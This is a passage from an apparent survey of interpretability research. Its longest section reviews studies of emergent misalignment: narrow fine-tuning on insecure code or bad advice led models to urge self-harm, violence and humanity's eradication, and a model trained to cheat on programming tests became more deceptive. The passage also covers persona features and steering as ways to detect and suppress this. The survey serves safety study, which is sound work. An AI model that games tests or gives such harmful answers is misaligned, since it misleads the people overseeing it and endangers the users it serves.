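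In Pythia language models, the influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to change around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. At first, opening and closing brackets each helped the model predict the other, but this soon reversed. Lee and colleagues did not retrain these models, and they acknowledge that the theory describes an idealised learner whose connection to ordinary gradient descent is still unclear. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead measured how far each example moves a model towards its final weights, and also found that the most influential examples change during pretraining.

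Methods that add up influence over the whole of training can hide such changes. An example that lowers a loss by 3 in one stage and raises it by 3 in another has a total influence of 0. This total may be the correct overall effect, but it hides the example's part in forming an ability.

Changing the data for only part of a training run takes less compute than full retraining. Lee and colleagues gave repeated patterns extra weight while training a small language model. Induction heads formed much sooner when they added the weight just as the circuit was beginning to form than when they added it earlier. Matlin and colleagues recommend similar experiments that branch off from saved checkpoints. A short branch measures the data's effect at that stage without assuming that training is linear, but it can't show what would have happened if the data had been missing from the start.

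## A test case: broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Researchers can also study the effect of training data by fine-tuning a finished model and comparing it with the original. The best-known surprising result from such experiments is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned from narrow training spreads to unrelated conversations. Researchers have since examined the affected models with many of the methods described so far, so the case shows how well these methods explain an unexpected change and whether they could have predicted it.

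### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

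In these studies, another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misalignment rates of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 preregistered questions, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions.

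Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the requests said the insecure code was for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version largely avoided the broad misalignment, although the code was nearly identical. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which also seems to depend on what the conversation implies about the person writing the code.

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. But these models gave harmful answers to harmless questions and could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the result was surprising because people describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the outcome as "being generally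 evil", and the first description gives no reason to expect the second.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI caused the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model that they rewarded for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspected that the model already had a representation of broadly bad behaviour that training could easily strengthen.

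To look for it, they went through four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training data.
2. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
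4. Read the texts that activate those ten features.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

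The proposed explanation is that the model learned many personas from its original training text. Amplifying a bad persona lowers the fine-tuning loss by making bad advice more likely, but that persona also affects answers on other subjects.

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models, which makes this weaker evidence. But the separation also held for models trained on subtly wrong advice, which they had not used for the ranking.

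They then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The feature rose with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature therefore responded to a smaller share of bad data than the misalignment score did, but because each proportion was a separate training run, this doesn't show that the feature would give an earlier warning within a single run.

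OpenAI says the work could lead to an early-warning system, and one result supports this. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than that of a model trained on honest solutions, and it was more deceptive on other tests. Without those other tests, a developer couldn't tell whether a rise in the feature reflected real misbehaviour or was a false alarm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

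### Small adapters and a shared direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in small open models, which are easier to take apart. They used adapters, which leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes the output of one weight matrix $W$ from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are trained vectors. Whatever the input $x$, the adapter can add only some multiple of $b$. If the matrix has 5,120 rows and columns, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million.

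A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team also tested models with as few as half a billion parameters, and that models with 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. The training data consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

Soligo and colleagues then averaged a model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many models with different fine-tuning more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggested the models had converged on one representation of misalignment.

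That conclusion now looks too broad. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more varied data on two 32-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
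| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Using the shared direction as a general safeguard would therefore have made this model more misaligned.

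In GPT-4o, however, the toxic persona feature became more active in both the code and the advice models. The two findings may be compatible, because an average difference between two sets of answers includes everything that differs between them, such as a tendency to write code. Two models could therefore share a feature and still have different average directions.

### The abrupt transition

Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition during training, in which the adapter's vectors changed direction. To detect such a turn at step $t$, researchers compare the adapter vector $v$ five steps earlier and five steps later:

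$$\cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\ v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this transition while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. A turn appeared around step 200 of the first round but not in the later rounds, even though the good advice had realigned the model. Turner's team had also seen a spike in the size of the gradients, but Rao and colleagues found no clear spike. They measured gradients on a larger adapter, so this part of the comparison isn't exact. At most, the turn accompanies the first change in behaviour. The all-or-nothing cutoff at 30 could also make that change look sharper than it is, just as such metrics can exaggerate jumps between model sizes.

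Rao and colleagues also found that only 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and that the model was then hard to make misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had similarly reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check answer lengths in such experiments.

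### What steering establishes

The rise in the toxic persona feature is an association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. Steering provides evidence at the second level, intervention, because adding the direction is enough to produce misaligned answers and subtracting it can suppress them. Subtraction is limited evidence about the original cause, because it could suppress misaligned answers even if something else had produced them.

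Steering doesn't rule out causes of misalignment besides this direction, and there is evidence that others exist. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

Nadaf's experiments come closer to showing why training produces the effect, because he intervened during training as well as afterwards. Before any fine-tuning, he gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers with the speaker described as either reckless or careful. He used the differences in activations to derive a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across medicine, finance, sport and code.

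He then fine-tuned the model with those directions removed from its activations throughout. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But the model trained without the directions also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad adviser, so the result doesn't explain why training on a narrow bad behaviour causes broad misalignment.

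Removing the directions after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the rest came through other routes, or this was a weaker way to block the same one. The method of intervention also matters during training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning at right angles to one such direction reduced misalignment. Nadaf describes another experiment in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the steering.

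At the counterfactual level, the question is whether a particular model would have stayed aligned if it had never learned the bad persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that steering single persona features produced up to 62% misalignment in four open models, and they traced these features to web documents about villains and domination. To answer the counterfactual question, researchers would have to train a model without such documents and then repeat the fine-tuning.

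### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model learned after its original training. In the later layers, the misaligned model's activations became more like those of the base model, which had not been through alignment training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this, since misaligned models' scores on individual questions correlated at about 0.3 with the base model's. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment in a model that had no safety training.

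*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. To distinguish this from a shift towards a bad persona, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve how it answers questionnaires as different characters. If the assistant still became misaligned, the shift would not require this damage.

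Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts similar to the training data. Models that they instructed to be evil, without fine-tuning, did not consistently show this pattern, although one of the four showed it about as strongly as its fine-tuned counterpart. This is good evidence against a complete switch of persona, but weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning could amplify a persona more on some prompts than on others.

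Another explanation is that the model infers a bad author from the training examples, which would explain the result of the security-course control. Nadaf's evidence is mixed. The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. After 375 steps, however, the insecure-code models gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational models gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order in the much larger GPT-4o.

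None of these accounts explains why training doesn't produce a model that gives bad advice on only one subject. In a 2026 paper that Zhang and colleagues summarise, Soligo and colleagues reported that the general solution is more efficient and stable than the narrow one, and therefore easier for training to reach. This resembles how weight decay favoured the rotation algorithm over memorisation in grokking.

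Researchers have tested these accounts on different models and data, so the results don't show which account is best, as Domingues and colleagues point out. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same procedure and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, so an explanation that predicts only the overall rate may be wrong about what changed.

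### Predicting the effect in advance

These studies mostly predicted which questions a model would answer badly after training on a dataset already known to cause emergent misalignment. None of them used a model's internals to forecast which new datasets would cause it and then checked the forecast.

Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt. For a test prompt with activations $h_q$ in the original model, they measured its distance from the average activations $\mu_D$ on the training prompts:

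$$d(q, D) = 1 - \cos(h_q, \mu_D)$$

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The figure probably overstates how well the method would predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the layer that worked best, which they could identify only after fine-tuning. The distance also failed to predict the effect of adding random tokens to a prompt, which could change the answers considerably.

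Rewriting advice as code without changing its content moved the training data further from ordinary questions on the same measure. Models trained on the code versions also had a misalignment rate that was 52.5% lower on average. But Li and colleagues used the distances to interpret differences between datasets they had already tested, so this wasn't a forecast either.

Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variance. Nadaf used the first training step to predict how far each group of questions would shift towards misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of this correlation arose because some questions were easier to shift under any training, including the educational control. The measure would have failed as a way to choose between datasets, because it predicted a stronger push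 towards misalignment from ordinary harmless chat than from insecure code.

Data attribution offers a more direct way to find dangerous examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while training on a different 5% produced only 20%. However, both selections came from data the researchers already knew was harmful, whereas a developer would need to recognise the danger in data that looks harmless.

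## Making mechanisms easier to recover

Most of the methods so far start with an ordinary trained network and look for a simple description of it, but ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having one. Some researchers have therefore trained networks with fewer connections, decomposed weights instead of activations, trained surrogates on interventions as well as outputs, or collected data that separates the concepts they want to find.

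### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. This makes it easy to spread a concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. (Gao also led OpenAI's study of autoencoders for GPT-4.)

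Researchers trained small models on Python code. After every update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections that the model needs for other things.

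The researchers then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task.

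The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, whose sign determines whether the closing mark is single or double. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also do other things on other text.

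Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. With a made-up threshold of 0.15, this method works on short lists but fails in two predictable ways:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model treats the list as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
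| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 11 | 0.18 | Nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and found them in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The confirmed predictions are better evidence for the circuit than a good ablation score, because they concerned inputs outside the original task. However, the researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

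### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because GPUs are designed for dense matrices. Making the weights sparser also makes a model less capable. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its circuits, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

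Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it tested. But a single weight can take part in several circuits, so an explanation that holds on one kind of text may be incomplete.

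To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and a dense model's. They ran hybrids that began in one model and finished in the other, and trained the sparse model to keep the hybrids' predictions close to the dense model's. With $L$ layers, there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, so they trained only on hybrids that switched models once.

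They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, and translated that change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of outputting a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that changes translated through the bridge can control the dense model, but they might act through a route the dense model doesn't normally use.

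Sparse training addresses superposition, but these experiments tested it only on simple Python prediction tasks, not on an emergent capability. The researchers left building bridges for behaviours such as deception and refusal to future work.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into pieces without changing the network. A transcoder has a different architecture from the layer it replaces, so it can learn computations that the layer doesn't perform. Parameter decomposition reduces this risk because its pieces add up to the network's own weights, but the same weights can still be split in many ways.

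The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, tried to split a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original, are as simple as possible, and are mostly not needed for any one input. Each piece took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess how many pieces would be active at once, and the method used gradients to estimate which ones mattered.

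Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. They wrote each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where piece $c$ reads the activations along direction $v_c$ and writes along direction $u_c$. A small trained network estimates the piece's importance $g_c(x)$ for input $x$, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, the method multiplies each piece by

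$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary piece stays at full strength, while a removable one can end up at any strength. Leaving out a layer-by-layer version of the middle term, the objective is

$$\|W - \textstyle\sum_c u_c v_c^\top\|^2 + \beta_1 D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

where $W'$ is the matrix with the random strengths applied, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $p$ are settings. The last term pushes the method to call as few pieces necessary as it can.

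The random strengths prevent a mistake that simpler ablations can make. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removed them together could wrongly classify both as unnecessary. But at strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, they change the score by 2.1, which shows that they matter.

Overdetermination is still a problem for this method. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the output, the method can classify one as necessary and the other as removable, which hides the second pathway.

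### Toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they could work out. In a network that represented five features in two dimensions, the pieces matched the true directions almost perfectly. Their lengths were within about 1% of the true values, while the earlier method's pieces were about 10% too short. The new method also worked on a network with 40 features in ten dimensions.

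The researchers then inserted a layer that copied its two-dimensional input unchanged. The new method correctly split this layer into two pieces, but the earlier method failed. A transcoder could keep producing narrower features for such a layer as its dictionary grew.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons. In the weights leading into the neurons, the new method found one piece for each function. In the weights leading out, the earlier method had found about 100 separate pieces, but the new method found a single block of 50 that worked together. The researchers hadn't known which result was right, and they preferred the new one partly because it reproduced the network's computation more cleanly. This part of the test is therefore only limited evidence that the method recovers known mechanisms.

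### From toy models to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stronger version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million outside the token embeddings. VPD uses random strengths and also an adversary, which searches for whichever strengths of the supposedly removable pieces change the output most.

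The result had about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. In one attention layer, removing the interaction between one query piece and one key piece eliminated attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. An analysis of one head at a time could easily have missed this shared mechanism.

VPD also avoided a problem with transcoders, whose features become more specific as the dictionary grows. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the unneeded ones would switch on at random strengths and spoil the output.

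Its fidelity was less impressive. The last column below shows what fraction of its training compute the original model had used when it predicted text equally well.

| Pieces kept | Loss on new text | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Removable pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

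Removing all the pieces with an importance of zero did much more damage than leaving them at random strengths, even though it should have made almost no difference. Those pieces evidently still did something useful together.

The adversary found larger failures. After 20 steps of its search, the predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to the adversary might be too strict, because the adversary could combine many small, meaningless interactions into a large effect. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

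They also edited one piece by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning a small adapter on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, the adapter had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more across the whole dataset. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so other edits may be harder.

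The Alignment Forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A reader asked whether the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. If so, it might work poorly for mechanisms that are active most of the time, which could include a mechanism for sustained deception.

A test on larger models was less encouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B and one in Qwen3 8B. For each piece of a matrix, they gave a language model four texts on which that piece was active and one on which another piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. With VPD's pieces, the answers were correct 20% of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen. With pieces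 from ASPD, the paper's own method, they were correct 62% and 57% of the time. ASPD ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations and is trained to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the model's final output.

They ran VPD themselves, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. They tried raising the importance threshold above which a piece counts as active, but the scores on the larger models stayed near chance. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD helped a little.

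Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. They found pieces that matched known steps in the indirect-object circuit, including some in a head that reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Removing one pair of pieces from that head's weights greatly weakened its characteristic attention pattern. GPT-2 small is the largest model that these studies decomposed across the whole network. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they decomposed only one matrix. None of the studies examined an emergent capability.

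### Training on responses to change

ASPD's pieces were easier to interpret, but its training doesn't include VPD's ablations. Cao and colleagues tested a transcoder-like method with VPD's objectives for ablation and for matching the original weights, and adding them made its results worse on many measures. The same objectives had mixed effects in VPD. This is a negative result for readability and precise editing, but those measures don't show whether a surrogate responds to ablations as the network does. Making a surrogate do that may conflict with making it readable and precisely editable.

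Transcoders can also learn from the network's responses to small changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal called Jacobian matching. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and the proposal adds a penalty for differences between the two tables:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \gamma\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x)-J_{\mathrm{TC}}(x)\|^2$$

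where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Olah's absolute-value network shows why this could help. At the memorised input (1, 1, 1, 0, …), the transcoder's output was exactly right. But for the first three inputs and outputs, the slopes are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

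if $\lambda = 1$. Six of the nine slopes are wrong, so the penalty would discourage the memorised feature even though the reconstruction error there is zero.

Matching slopes from the inputs doesn't always expose a skipped step. In the Boolean network, when $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, the two-step computation of the final answer simplifies to

$$i = e+g-1 = a-b+c-d-3$$

A single first-layer feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, gives the same answer and slopes for $i$ at this input without using $e$ or $g$. To detect the difference, training would have to change $e$ or $g$ directly and compare the effects on $i$.

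Some evidence suggests that training on mixed models helps. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to study differences between reasoning models and other models, with an extra "bridging" loss that helps their outputs work with the model's later computation. Without this loss, the transcoders still reconstructed activations very accurately, but the model's predictions changed more when transcoders replaced its layers, especially when they replaced the last several together. Replacing whole layers doesn't test whether individual features have the right effects. The study is closer to studying a new capability than the Python tasks were, but it measures how well the replacements fit, not whether they reveal how the model reasons.

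Training a transcoder on the network's final output is not enough by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD needed fewer active pieces than standard transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on matching objectives. The transcoders then did well on the objective they were trained on but worse on others, while VPD was more consistent across objectives. Transcoders trained on the final output were also harder to interpret than VPD's pieces.

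There is less evidence that changing the sparsity penalty helps. One reader tried a change on transcoders for Qwen 3, and it made little difference. VPD adds a penalty on pieces that are needed often, but this penalty is meant to separate unrelated computations that share a piece and doesn't directly stop a surrogate from skipping steps.

### What has to vary

Even a surrogate trained on many interventions may describe the network in terms of the wrong concepts. Causal representation learning studies when a method can recover the right ones, including what data would be enough. It assumes that some underlying concepts $c$ produced the data, and aims to recover them up to harmless changes in order and scale.

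Without further assumptions this is impossible. If activations are a linear mixture $Ac$ of the concepts, then for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Ac = (AM^{-1})(Mc)$$

so $Mc$ explains the activations just as well as $c$, even if each entry of $Mc$ blends several concepts. This is one reason a sparse autoencoder's readable features need not be the only ones that fit.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proposes learning from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. The autoencoder reconstructs the difference between their activations, $\delta^z$, using as few active features as possible. Under the paper's assumptions, its encoder $\hat r$ satisfies

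$$\hat r(\delta^z) = PD\,\delta^c_V$$

where $\delta^c_V$ lists the changes in the concepts that vary in the data, $D$ rescales them and $P$ reorders them. Each learned feature then corresponds to one concept, and its decoder direction can steer that concept.

The guarantee depends on which concepts change together. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, sentiment and topic change together in every pair, so the method can't recover either one separately. If a change in sentiment moves the activations by (1, 0) and a change in topic moves them by (0, 1), every pair shows only the sum, (1, 1).

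| Pairs in the data | Sparsest set of features |
|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic always change together | (1, 1) |
| Some change both, and others change only sentiment | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Some change only sentiment, and others change only topic | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

In the first row, one feature that mixes sentiment and topic explains every pair, and more pairs of the same kind won't separate the two. Adding pairs that change only sentiment isolates sentiment but not topic, because the mixed feature still describes the other pairs with a single number. In the third row, the sparsest features are sentiment and topic.

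Collecting such pairs may be difficult, and researchers can't easily check that nothing else changed. The theory also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many features as there are concepts that vary, a number researchers usually don't know. The sparse shift paper reports that the method still recovers concepts reasonably well with extra features, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover that case.

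Joshi and colleagues point out that a guarantee of this kind doesn't depend on model size. It could therefore apply to a very large model if the assumptions held there. But sentiment and topic are familiar concepts, so the example doesn't show how the method would handle an emergent capability. Research on emergent misalignment suggests what suitable data might look like. Bad advice usually comes with signs of a bad adviser, but Nadaf separated the two by keeping the answers the same and changing only the description of the speaker. He could do this because he already suspected that the speaker's character mattered. Researchers wouldn't know which pairs to collect for a capability that nobody had anticipated, and the guarantee covers only concepts that vary in the data.

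## Testing whether a causal claim holds

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large network, so researchers can't check an explanation against it. But they can test the method that produced the explanation on networks where they know the answer. These include networks with random weights, which can't have learned the mechanism in question, and networks that researchers built to contain it.

### Networks with random weights

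*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns random networks into a statistical test with four steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and score the resulting explanation, for example by a probe's accuracy.
2. Make $B$ copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Run the whole method again on every copy and score each result in the same way.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

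$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such copies}}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equivalent to another random draw alongside the $B$ random networks, and each of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to score highest. With 20 random networks, the trained one would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest by luck, which gives a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches its score, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

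Twenty random networks are enough for only one such test. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the standard correction, dividing the threshold by 12, needs about 240.

The researchers tried the test on linear probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Random layers scramble the information about which words a review contains without destroying it, so a probe can presumably still pick up on a word like "awful". Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers. Where a probe doesn't do significantly better than those on random networks, its success is no evidence that training put the information in that layer, though the layer may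 still contain it.

Which parts of a model to randomise depends on the question. In a test on place names, researchers kept a small Pythia model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and only that difference can count as something the layers learned. If the researchers had compared the trained layers only with guessing, they would have attributed all of the explained variance to what those layers learned.

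Other methods also return plausible explanations of random networks. The saliency maps that some gradient methods produce for images are one example.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in other texts activate that feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores were near chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector. The measure can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it can't separate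 what the network learned from what was already in the text.

A simple extra measurement did separate them. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's responses across tokens is 0 if it responds to one token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks. The rise would be expected if features in later layers stand for more abstract things. But the control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy is a good sign only when the feature's description also works.

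### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values throughout training. Another fixed the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or above. They trained all three versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with ordinary autoencoders.

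| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Autoencoders with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

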